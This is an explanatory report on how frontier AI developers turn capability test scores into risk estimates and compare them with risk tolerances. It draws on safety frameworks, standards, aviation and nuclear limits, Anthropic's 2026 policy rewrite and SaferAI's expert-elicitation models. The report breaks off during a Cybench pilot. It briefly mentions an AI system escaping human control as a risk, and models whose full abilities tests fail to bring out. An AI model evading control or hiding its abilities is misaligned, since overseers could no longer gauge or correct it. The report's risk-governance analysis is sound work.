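# From AI test results to risk levels and risk tolerances: how the mapping is justified and recorded

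## What lies between a test score and a risk level

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The tests yield a score, or an expert's finding about what the model can do. From these results the company declares a risk level, which rates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, in numbers or in a word such as "low". It then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Whether the risk level is acceptable depends on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a developer or regulator has decided not to exceed.

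Two models with the same test score can pose different levels of risk. Suppose they score equally on a test of biological knowledge, but one developer lets anyone download its model while the other lets only a few of its own staff use it. The risks differ because access differs. Scores and risks are also expressed in different units. A score might be the share of questions that a model answered correctly, whereas a statement of risk looks more like the example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024): by releasing a system, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that the system's instructions help a malicious actor obtain a biological weapon. Getting from the score to such a statement requires a good deal of further information.

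### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which developers publish their rules for getting from test results to decisions. They set out which severe risks a company tests for, its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023.

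At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. The UK Government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. The practice began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the same voluntary practice.

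Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer picks a risk domain, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and describes a capability threshold within it. The threshold is a level of ability that would call for stronger protection, such as being able to give significant help to a would-be weapon-maker with only basic technical training. Tests then show whether the model has that ability. If it does, the developer must apply stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model, or stop. Not every policy includes all the same elements. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to bring out a model's full ability during testing in only seven. The frameworks are also still changing. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version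 includes rules for periodic Risk Reports and for outside review of them.

### From score to decision

A complete argument goes from the score to a level of capability, then to the likelihood and severity of harm, and finally to a decision based on comparing that estimate with the tolerance. The test provides evidence for the first step, but the later steps depend on assumptions that have to come from outside the test.

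Inferring a capability from a score requires assuming that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure and that the testers got the best out of the model. Either assumption can be wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the result, and a model that refuses to answer can look like one that does not know the answer.

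How much one has to assume depends on the kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice from an association of developers, distinguishes three approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. It is cheap, but it works only if the older judgment was right and if general benchmarks rise and fall with dangerous ability.
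- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and success, such as practical laboratory work. If the experts have picked the wrong obstacle, a reassuring result means little.
- A threat simulation has novices work through a substantial part of an attack scenario in simulated form, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often the first group succeeds. This removes the need to guess at bottlenecks. The simulation must still resemble the real task, and the groups must be large enough to reveal a difference.

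Even when a capability is well established, its consequences depend on the world around the model. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is advice from two international standards bodies to people who write safety standards. It divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For an AI model, exposure would cover how many malicious people can access it. The hazardous event would be one of them trying to use the model for harm and succeeding, and the chance of limiting the damage would depend on vaccines, police work or network defences. Koessler and colleagues similarly list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. None of these factors is a property of the model, so capability tests can't measure them. Developers have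 to estimate them, ideally with a risk model that traces each step from capability to harm.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less often asked how likely that was. This is a serious omission, because a risk level can't be assigned to a harm without knowing its probability. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that test results "alone cannot express risk" and that developers still had little guidance on using them in risk models.

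The estimate can be compared with a tolerance only if a tolerance exists and uses the same units. US aviation rules, for example, state a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable in hindsight. Koessler and colleagues see fixing the tolerance in advance as a guard against this, but they concede that a fixed limit creates a temptation to lower the estimate instead.

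Even a clear comparison does not settle the decision. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards and estimate again, which is the loop that Guide 51 prescribes, but the second estimate depends on an assumption about how well the safeguards work. If the risk is within the limit, the developer may still hesitate because the estimate is unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk tolerances to inform such decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

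### The vocabulary of the standards

Older industries have settled names for these steps. ISO 31000 is the general international guideline on managing risk, and ISO 31073 is the vocabulary that goes with it; the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces the vocabulary without changes. To see how the terms apply to AI, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, set five developers' frameworks beside the standards. Their comparison gives these rough equivalents:

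| Term | Meaning in ISO 31073 | Usual counterpart in a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The "terms of reference" for judging how significant a risk is | Capability thresholds |
| Risk analysis | Understanding a risk and determining its level | Tests of the model, with some modelling of threats |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing the analysis with the criteria, to see whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable | Checking the model's capability against the threshold |
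| Risk treatment | Modifying the risk | Safeguards, or a halt |

AI developers and the standards use the word "evaluation" differently. Developers use it for a test of what a model can do, which the standards treat as one part of risk analysis. In the standards, a risk evaluation is the later step of comparing the results of that analysis with the criteria, and it involves no testing of the model. A company can therefore report dozens of evaluations without having carried out a risk evaluation.

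The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. An organisation's risk tolerance is therefore its readiness to bear the risk left after treatment in pursuit of its own objectives. Guide 51 defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm to people, property or the environment and the severity of that harm. A tolerable risk is then one that people accept "based on the current values of society". Under the ISO 31073 definition, a lost product launch is as much a risk to a company as a stolen model. Ziosi and colleagues use ISO 31000 for the order of the steps but give priority to Guide 51 for their content, because they see the main aim with frontier AI as protecting human life and physical integrity.

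Four further terms specify which risk someone is talking about. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, regardless of what else exists. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the internet or competitors' models.

A developer that claims only "low risk" leaves open whether the claim assumes safeguards and what the risk is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' baselines included human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and rivals' models. If the baseline rises with every release, each new model can add little risk relative to it while the total risk keeps growing.

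### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Most developers don't work through the whole chain each time they finish a model. They test the model, check whether it has reached a capability threshold, and act on the result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the frameworks, and says providers commonly use model capability as a proxy for risk.

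The reason is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, and Koessler and colleagues regard direct estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable. In a passage of its framework that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative capability thresholds because they leave room for flexibility while understanding of risk assessment is "nascent and evolving". Training compute is even easier to measure than capability. Anyone with the training records can count the computing operations used to train a model, and the EU AI Act uses a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> to pick out models for closer attention. But the count is an even less direct measure of harm than capability is, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

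Capability thresholds can be a legitimate shortcut if someone has already done the longer reasoning about risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that the developer first fix a risk tolerance, then build risk models, and then set the threshold at the capability where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. Later tests against the threshold can then rely on that reasoning. Without it, a threshold only describes something that sounds dangerous. It may be too strict, because other obstacles would have prevented the harm anyway, and thresholds in different domains may unintentionally correspond to very different amounts of risk.

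Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards, mainly ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical-device standard ISO 14971. They chose these five frameworks for being among the most established, not for being the best. They found that the frameworks mostly leave implicit why thresholds are set where they are and how test results translate into likelihood and severity. Where a developer uses several methods, its framework often does not explain how the results are combined. It is also unclear whether tiers of the same rank in different domains represent the same level of risk. Anthropic was among the most explicit about its reasons, but its explanation was that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains the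 origin of the levels but not why any one of them is set where it is.

The comparison also shows weaknesses in the standards. Their drafters had narrower AI systems in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. General risk standards rarely include anything like the early-warning tests that some developers use to decide when a deeper assessment is due.

Ziosi and colleagues based this finding on the companies' policies, and they acknowledge that developers may do some of the missing reasoning internally. They read the 2025 versions, which predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes the same complaint about two of the companies. It says that OpenAI does not explain how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind refers to "ongoing analysis" without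 giving the details.

In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe a procedure for setting thresholds. OpenAI develops threat models for each domain, which an internal advisory group approves, and sets thresholds to match. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. These are sensible ways to find out which capabilities matter. But neither description includes a probability, so an outside reader cannot learn from it how likely harm becomes at the threshold, or why the company should act at that likelihood.

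## Setting the risk tolerance

A risk tolerance can justify acting at one level of capability rather than another, but only after someone writes it down. Doing so requires choosing a form for the limit, deciding whether it applies to all the risk a model poses or only to the risk the model adds, and settling who has the authority to set it.

### Forms of limit

The most compact tolerance is a single number, likelihood multiplied by severity, such as one expected death a year. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company using the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons can see whether it is treating one more leniently than the other. However, one death every year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death a year, and few people would regard them as the same risk.

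Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. The Dutch nuclear rule caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup>. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. The rule includes an extra aversion to large accidents, because the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

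A tolerance can also pair a described outcome with a probability. The outcome can be an injury or a death, or an event that might lead to one, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues expect the likelihood of such an event to be easier to estimate than the number of people it would kill. But it is harder to decide what likelihood is acceptable, because that depends on what would happen after the group had the weapon.

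Finally, a developer can describe the outcome without giving a probability. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to help with known chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. The developer then does not have to publish a number it could not defend, but two readers can accept the same sentence and still disagree tenfold about how much risk "significantly" permits. Anthropic acknowledges that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use purely qualitative limits.

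A limit that includes a probability also needs a scope, since the same figure can be strict or lenient depending on what it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to flying debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the permitted total about the same. If there had been thirty such hazards, separate limits of 30 in a million would have permitted a total of 900 in a million.

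The limit must likewise specify the period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit an AI company's business year, but a weapons project that took several years would then fall outside the limit. US nuclear regulators count risks to individuals within one mile of a plant, whereas people can use an AI model to cause harm anywhere in the world. The limit must also specify which harms to attribute to the model. A developer might include attacks that would not have happened without the model and exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers whose jobs AI has replaced.

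### What the aviation and nuclear figures measure

Koessler et al. and Ziosi et al. both cite aviation and nuclear power as examples of industries with numerical limits, but the best-known figures from these industries are easy to misread.

Aviation's "one in a billion per flight hour" appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on certifying large aircraft from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The figure is the highest average probability per flight hour that the FAA accepts for each catastrophic failure condition. This is a failure, or usually a combination of failures, that would kill at least two people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The figure is not the accepted chance of a crash, and the guidance states that its values are not accident-rate goals. An airliner has many possible failures of this kind, and crashes also have other causes.

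In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, which gave a ceiling of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such faults. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

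An AI developer that wanted to divide an overall tolerance among separate threats would have to make the same kind of assumption about how many threats there are. Aircraft engineers can at least list the parts of an aircraft, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model.

The FAA also does not rely on the number alone, even though aviation has decades of records on how often components fail. It does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule. Under the guidance, a design that meets the numbers has "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

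In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are an individual's risk of death per year. Koessler and colleagues instead give them as "per plant-year". For a member of the public, an annual risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, and a risk between the two is tolerable under certain conditions. For workers, the lower threshold is the same but the upper one is 1 in 1,000.

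A plant could meet a very low limit on each neighbour's risk and still be capable of killing thousands of them in a single accident. ONR therefore has a second pair of lines, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, for the combined chance of all accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more. This pair is the closer precedent for AI, where the main concern is a rare event with many victims.

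### "As low as reasonably practicable"

ONR's lines guide its inspectors but have no legal force. The law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains the test, which comes from a court judgment. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble that a safety measure would take, and may decline the measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

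Neither the courts nor the regulator has defined "grossly". For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, which it takes from evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. At that factor, an operator would have to adopt a measure that averted £1 million of expected harm unless the measure cost more than about £10 million.

Fixed limits give a company no reason to reduce risk further once it meets them. Under ALARP, a developer whose model posed a tolerable risk would still have to add any safeguard that was cheap relative to the protection it gave. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and argue that it leads to harmful risk aversion and holds back innovation. ALARP also requires an estimate of how much risk each safeguard removes, so it does not avoid the problem of measuring risk.

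A more serious difficulty in applying the nuclear precedent to AI is that ONR does not use its numerical framework for security decisions. Its reason is that a saboteur or thief is an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and whose behaviour cannot be estimated in the way many safety risks can. For security, it relies on the government's assessment of threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of possible targets, and the harm an attack could do. Terrorists with a biological weapon and criminals who break into a power grid are also intelligent adversaries. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical limits on AI accidents better than it supports limits on AI misuse, although many thresholds in developers' frameworks concern misuse.

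### Letting a risk limit guide the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to adopt numerical limits on harm anyway, chiefly to set capability thresholds. Their main argument is that these limits address what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold can be aimed at the wrong ability and lead a company to guard carefully against something harmless. A limit on harm also ties risk estimates to decisions. Without one, a company can publish its estimates and carry on as before. And because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for better or cheaper ones.

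The strongest objection is still that the estimates are unreliable, which Koessler and colleagues attribute to several causes. AI has caused few serious incidents that could be used to calculate rates, so estimates have to come from risk models and expert judgment. Those methods do badly with rare disasters and cannot include scenarios that nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attempt an attack and where society is vulnerable.

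How much this matters depends on the size of the error. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate is 1 in 100,000. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the model is still safely under the limit, but if it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the comparison doesn't show whether the model is under the limit.

A company that uses the risk limit to help set a capability threshold, and then relies mainly on capability tests, still depends on an unreliable risk estimate, because the estimate informed the threshold. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and so want the estimate to be weighed alongside expert judgment and engineering principles such as keeping several independent safeguards. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate could even leave a capability threshold unchanged when the estimate suggested moving it. If a company does compare a model's estimated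 risk directly with the limit, exceeding the limit might require it to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically stopping the release.

A limit that the company may override for good reason is a weak constraint. It is still better than a threshold with no stated probability, because outsiders can dispute a published figure and its assumptions.

One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest for the temptation to produce low estimates is to divide the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Assessors who see only one stage would find it harder to push the overall estimate towards the answer they want.

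### Absolute or marginal risk

A limit can apply to a model's absolute risk or only to its marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what already existed. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal limit where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Criminals broke into networks before they had AI models, so a developer is not responsible for all of the risk from cyberattacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

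They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is a far greater harm than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The result of a marginal comparison depends on the baseline. The four kinds that Ziosi and colleagues found in use differ in how easily they move:

| Baseline | What the developer compares | When the baseline moves |
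|---|---|---|
| Human performance | The model's ability with that of people | Slowly, unless the people use AI themselves |
| An earlier state of the world | Risk now with risk at some past time | Never, if the developer names a date and keeps to it |
| The company's previous model | The new model with the one before it | At every release |
| Competitors' models | The model with what rivals already offer | Whenever a rival releases a stronger model |

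A small allowance compounds when the baseline moves. Suppose a company allows each new model to pose 10% more risk than the last, starting from a baseline of 100. Five releases can raise the risk to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Every model passes the test, but the risk grows by 61%. If the company had kept the original baseline with the same allowance, the second release would have failed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that comparing models with those of competitors may make it worse. Two companies that each accept slightly more risk than the other's latest model poses can keep raising the risk without either breaking its own rule.

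Companies may also anticipate models that their rivals have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Fixing the baseline to a date prevents the drift. Anthropic does this in one place, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, where the example baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. European transport regulation instead uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Because no increase is permitted, the risk per system cannot creep upwards, but the total risk can still grow if there are more systems or more people use them.

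Developers reply that no company controls the total risk. If five companies offer models that would help an attacker equally, and one withdraws its model, the attacker can use one of the other four. An absolute limit that binds only one company may therefore cost it a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had not paused. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

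The argument largely depends on whether rivals' models are really substitutes for the company's own, and whether the company's continued presence at the frontier does more good than its models do harm. A company relying on the argument is poorly placed to judge either question impartially. A pause might also affect more than the company's own market share. GovAI's analysis of the policy suggests that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted others to act. If every developer reasons this way, all of them go ahead, and their decisions add up to a total risk that none of them can control.

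### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, while security strong enough to stop states from stealing its most capable models is now a recommendation for the industry.

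Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards the policy envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights (the files that hold a trained model) to be "currently not possible".

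Anthropic's old commitment was less firm than it looked. GovAI points to a clause in the first version that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though readers could easily take them to be binding. On GovAI's reading, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax if competitors lagged behind, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

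Absolute risk has not disappeared from the policy. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that analyses, for each threat, the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already pose. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on marginal grounds, the report must also:

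- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- describe the benefits of going ahead;
- list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval.

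Under the approval rule, people other than the executives making the marginal argument must review it. But the rule sets no level of absolute risk at which the board or the Trust would have to refuse approval.

The policy returns to a stricter standard only in some circumstances, and only for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or delay. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the total risk would probably be highest, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing outside the first two cases too.

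Researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they doubted that it would ever have paused. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Openly admitting that the risk is high is more useful to the public than making that argument, provided the company does so when the time comes.

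### Who should set the limit

At present, developers mostly set their own risk tolerances, and the main European rules allow this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 4 covers whether a model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) are acceptable.

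Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code must define its acceptance criteria in its safety framework before applying them to a model. For each systemic risk, it must set measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be defined in terms of capabilities and may also include other measures, such as risk estimates. For risks outside the Code's four named categories (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain how it will use the criteria and justify why using them keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Its judgment of whether the risks are acceptable must include a safety margin. If they are not acceptable, it may not proceed without further action.

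The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk. Two companies could choose very different levels and both comply, as long as each gave an adequate justification. Neither would have to state a probability of harm, because capability tiers are enough. But the Code does not allow a company to decide what is acceptable only after seeing the results.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers to set the risk tolerance, and that developers should set it only if no regulator has. Developers have some claim to the task because they know their models best, but they collect the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm.

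Companies and regulators can share the task of setting risk tolerances, as they do in British nuclear regulation. Operators choose their own risk measures and criteria, and ONR's inspectors judge the results against the regulator's published thresholds. These thresholds originated in Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B public inquiry, which recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the responsible regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public. HSE (1988) published these guidelines and revised them in 1992. The EU Code also leaves the criteria to companies, but it has no published thresholds.

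The public could also take part more directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to draw on public input, for instance through panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome. The argument for this is that AI companies have no special expertise in deciding how much to value future generations or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, because these are not technical questions.

Competition is another reason for governments to set limits. The argument that one company's restraint achieves nothing is much weaker when a rule binds every developer. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments were good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that developers do not gain by moving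 to the country with the laxest rules. GovAI concludes that a company which sees the problem as one of collective action should press harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

Governments would not find one agreed limit to adopt. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly probability that counts as unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and 100,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion, under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

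Weighing risks against benefits from scratch is rare and difficult. Maritime regulators have tried, using a ratio of benefit to risk taken from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

A regulator that set a figure would still have to check whether companies kept to it. Koessler and colleagues expect that the regulator would need considerable expertise, would have to examine companies' estimates case by case, and might have to produce estimates of its own.

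## Estimating harm from test results

To compare a model with a tolerance for harm, a developer has to turn the model's test results into an estimate of harm. The simplest way is to multiply how often the model fails in a situation by how often that situation arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model scored 0.978 on self-harm, a subject that comes up in roughly 5 of every 10,000 real uses. If the score is the share of safe responses, the model fails in 2.2% of those cases, or about once in 100,000 uses overall. A model with the same score would fail ten times as often overall if its users raised the subject ten times as often.

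This calculation suits harms that occur when a model answers badly in ordinary use. It doesn't suit deliberate misuse, because nobody is hurt when a model solves a task on a hacking benchmark. For misuse, the developer needs a risk model that quantifies, where possible, each step from capability to harm.

### The parts of a risk model

The most detailed public attempt to build such models for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that also rates developers' risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four quantities to get the expected harm per year:

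attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The quantities are separate because AI can affect each of them differently. A model might draw new people into crime, let existing criminals attack more often, make each attack more likely to work, or help the attacker demand a larger ransom. A benchmark provides the most evidence about whether attacks become more likely to work, and little about the other effects.

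The probability of success is usually the hardest part to estimate, so the method divides the attack into steps. If every step must work, the modeller estimates each step's probability assuming the earlier steps succeeded, then multiplies the probabilities. The assumption matters because attackers who get through the first obstacle tend to be more skilled than those who don't. If an attacker has two independent routes to the same goal, the modeller multiplies the chances of failure instead. For example, if the routes work with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chance that at least one works is 0.44.

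Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a particular test. But a model with many small steps leaves out routes that an expert would consider when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI has developed its method mainly for cyberattacks, where some historical data exist and the US dollar is a convenient unit for measuring harm. The method has six steps.

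1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack, which in its example gives 560 combinations. It removes the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favours those that have been common in the past and that AI seems likely to affect.

2. Build a risk model for each scenario. For cyberattacks, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack.

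3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI. The figures come from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews them. To see whether the review worked, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a test of one person.

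4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger. The team uses benchmarks because they are cheap and apply to many models. It wants tests that researchers accept, that resemble the steps of the attack, and that current models have not already mastered.

5. Estimate how the indicators change the risk. Specialists consider a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They then estimate each quantity in the risk model for an attacker who has that AI model. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a rough curve from test performance to risk.

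6. Combine the estimates. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that the expert considers plausible, and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a spread of possible values, which supports statements such as "there is an X% probability that yearly damage exceeds $Y".

The fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from specialists. SaferAI uses a version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers privately. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

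The spread from the sixth step represents the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It doesn't show how much harm could vary from year to year, so it probably understates the risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

If the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability, every estimate that uses those scores will be too low, and averaging across scenarios can't correct the error because they all share it.

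### The Cybench pilot

In a small study from March 2025, experts attempted the fifth step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate one probability from results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

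In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, gains access, installs malware, and steals data or money or collects a ransom. The experts estimated only whether the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware. They assumed that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full access to the AI model's abilities. The organisers told them that the probability of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

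The organisers chose five puzzles that were relevant to malware and ranged from easy to hard. For each one, the experts estimated how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. They worked from summaries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had drafted and one of Cybench's creators had checked.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for a final estimate. The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and put people from the same organisation in different groups.

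Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, two of them then could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the organisers discarded the answers of two who turned out to have misunderstood it. That left five people, whose final answers were:

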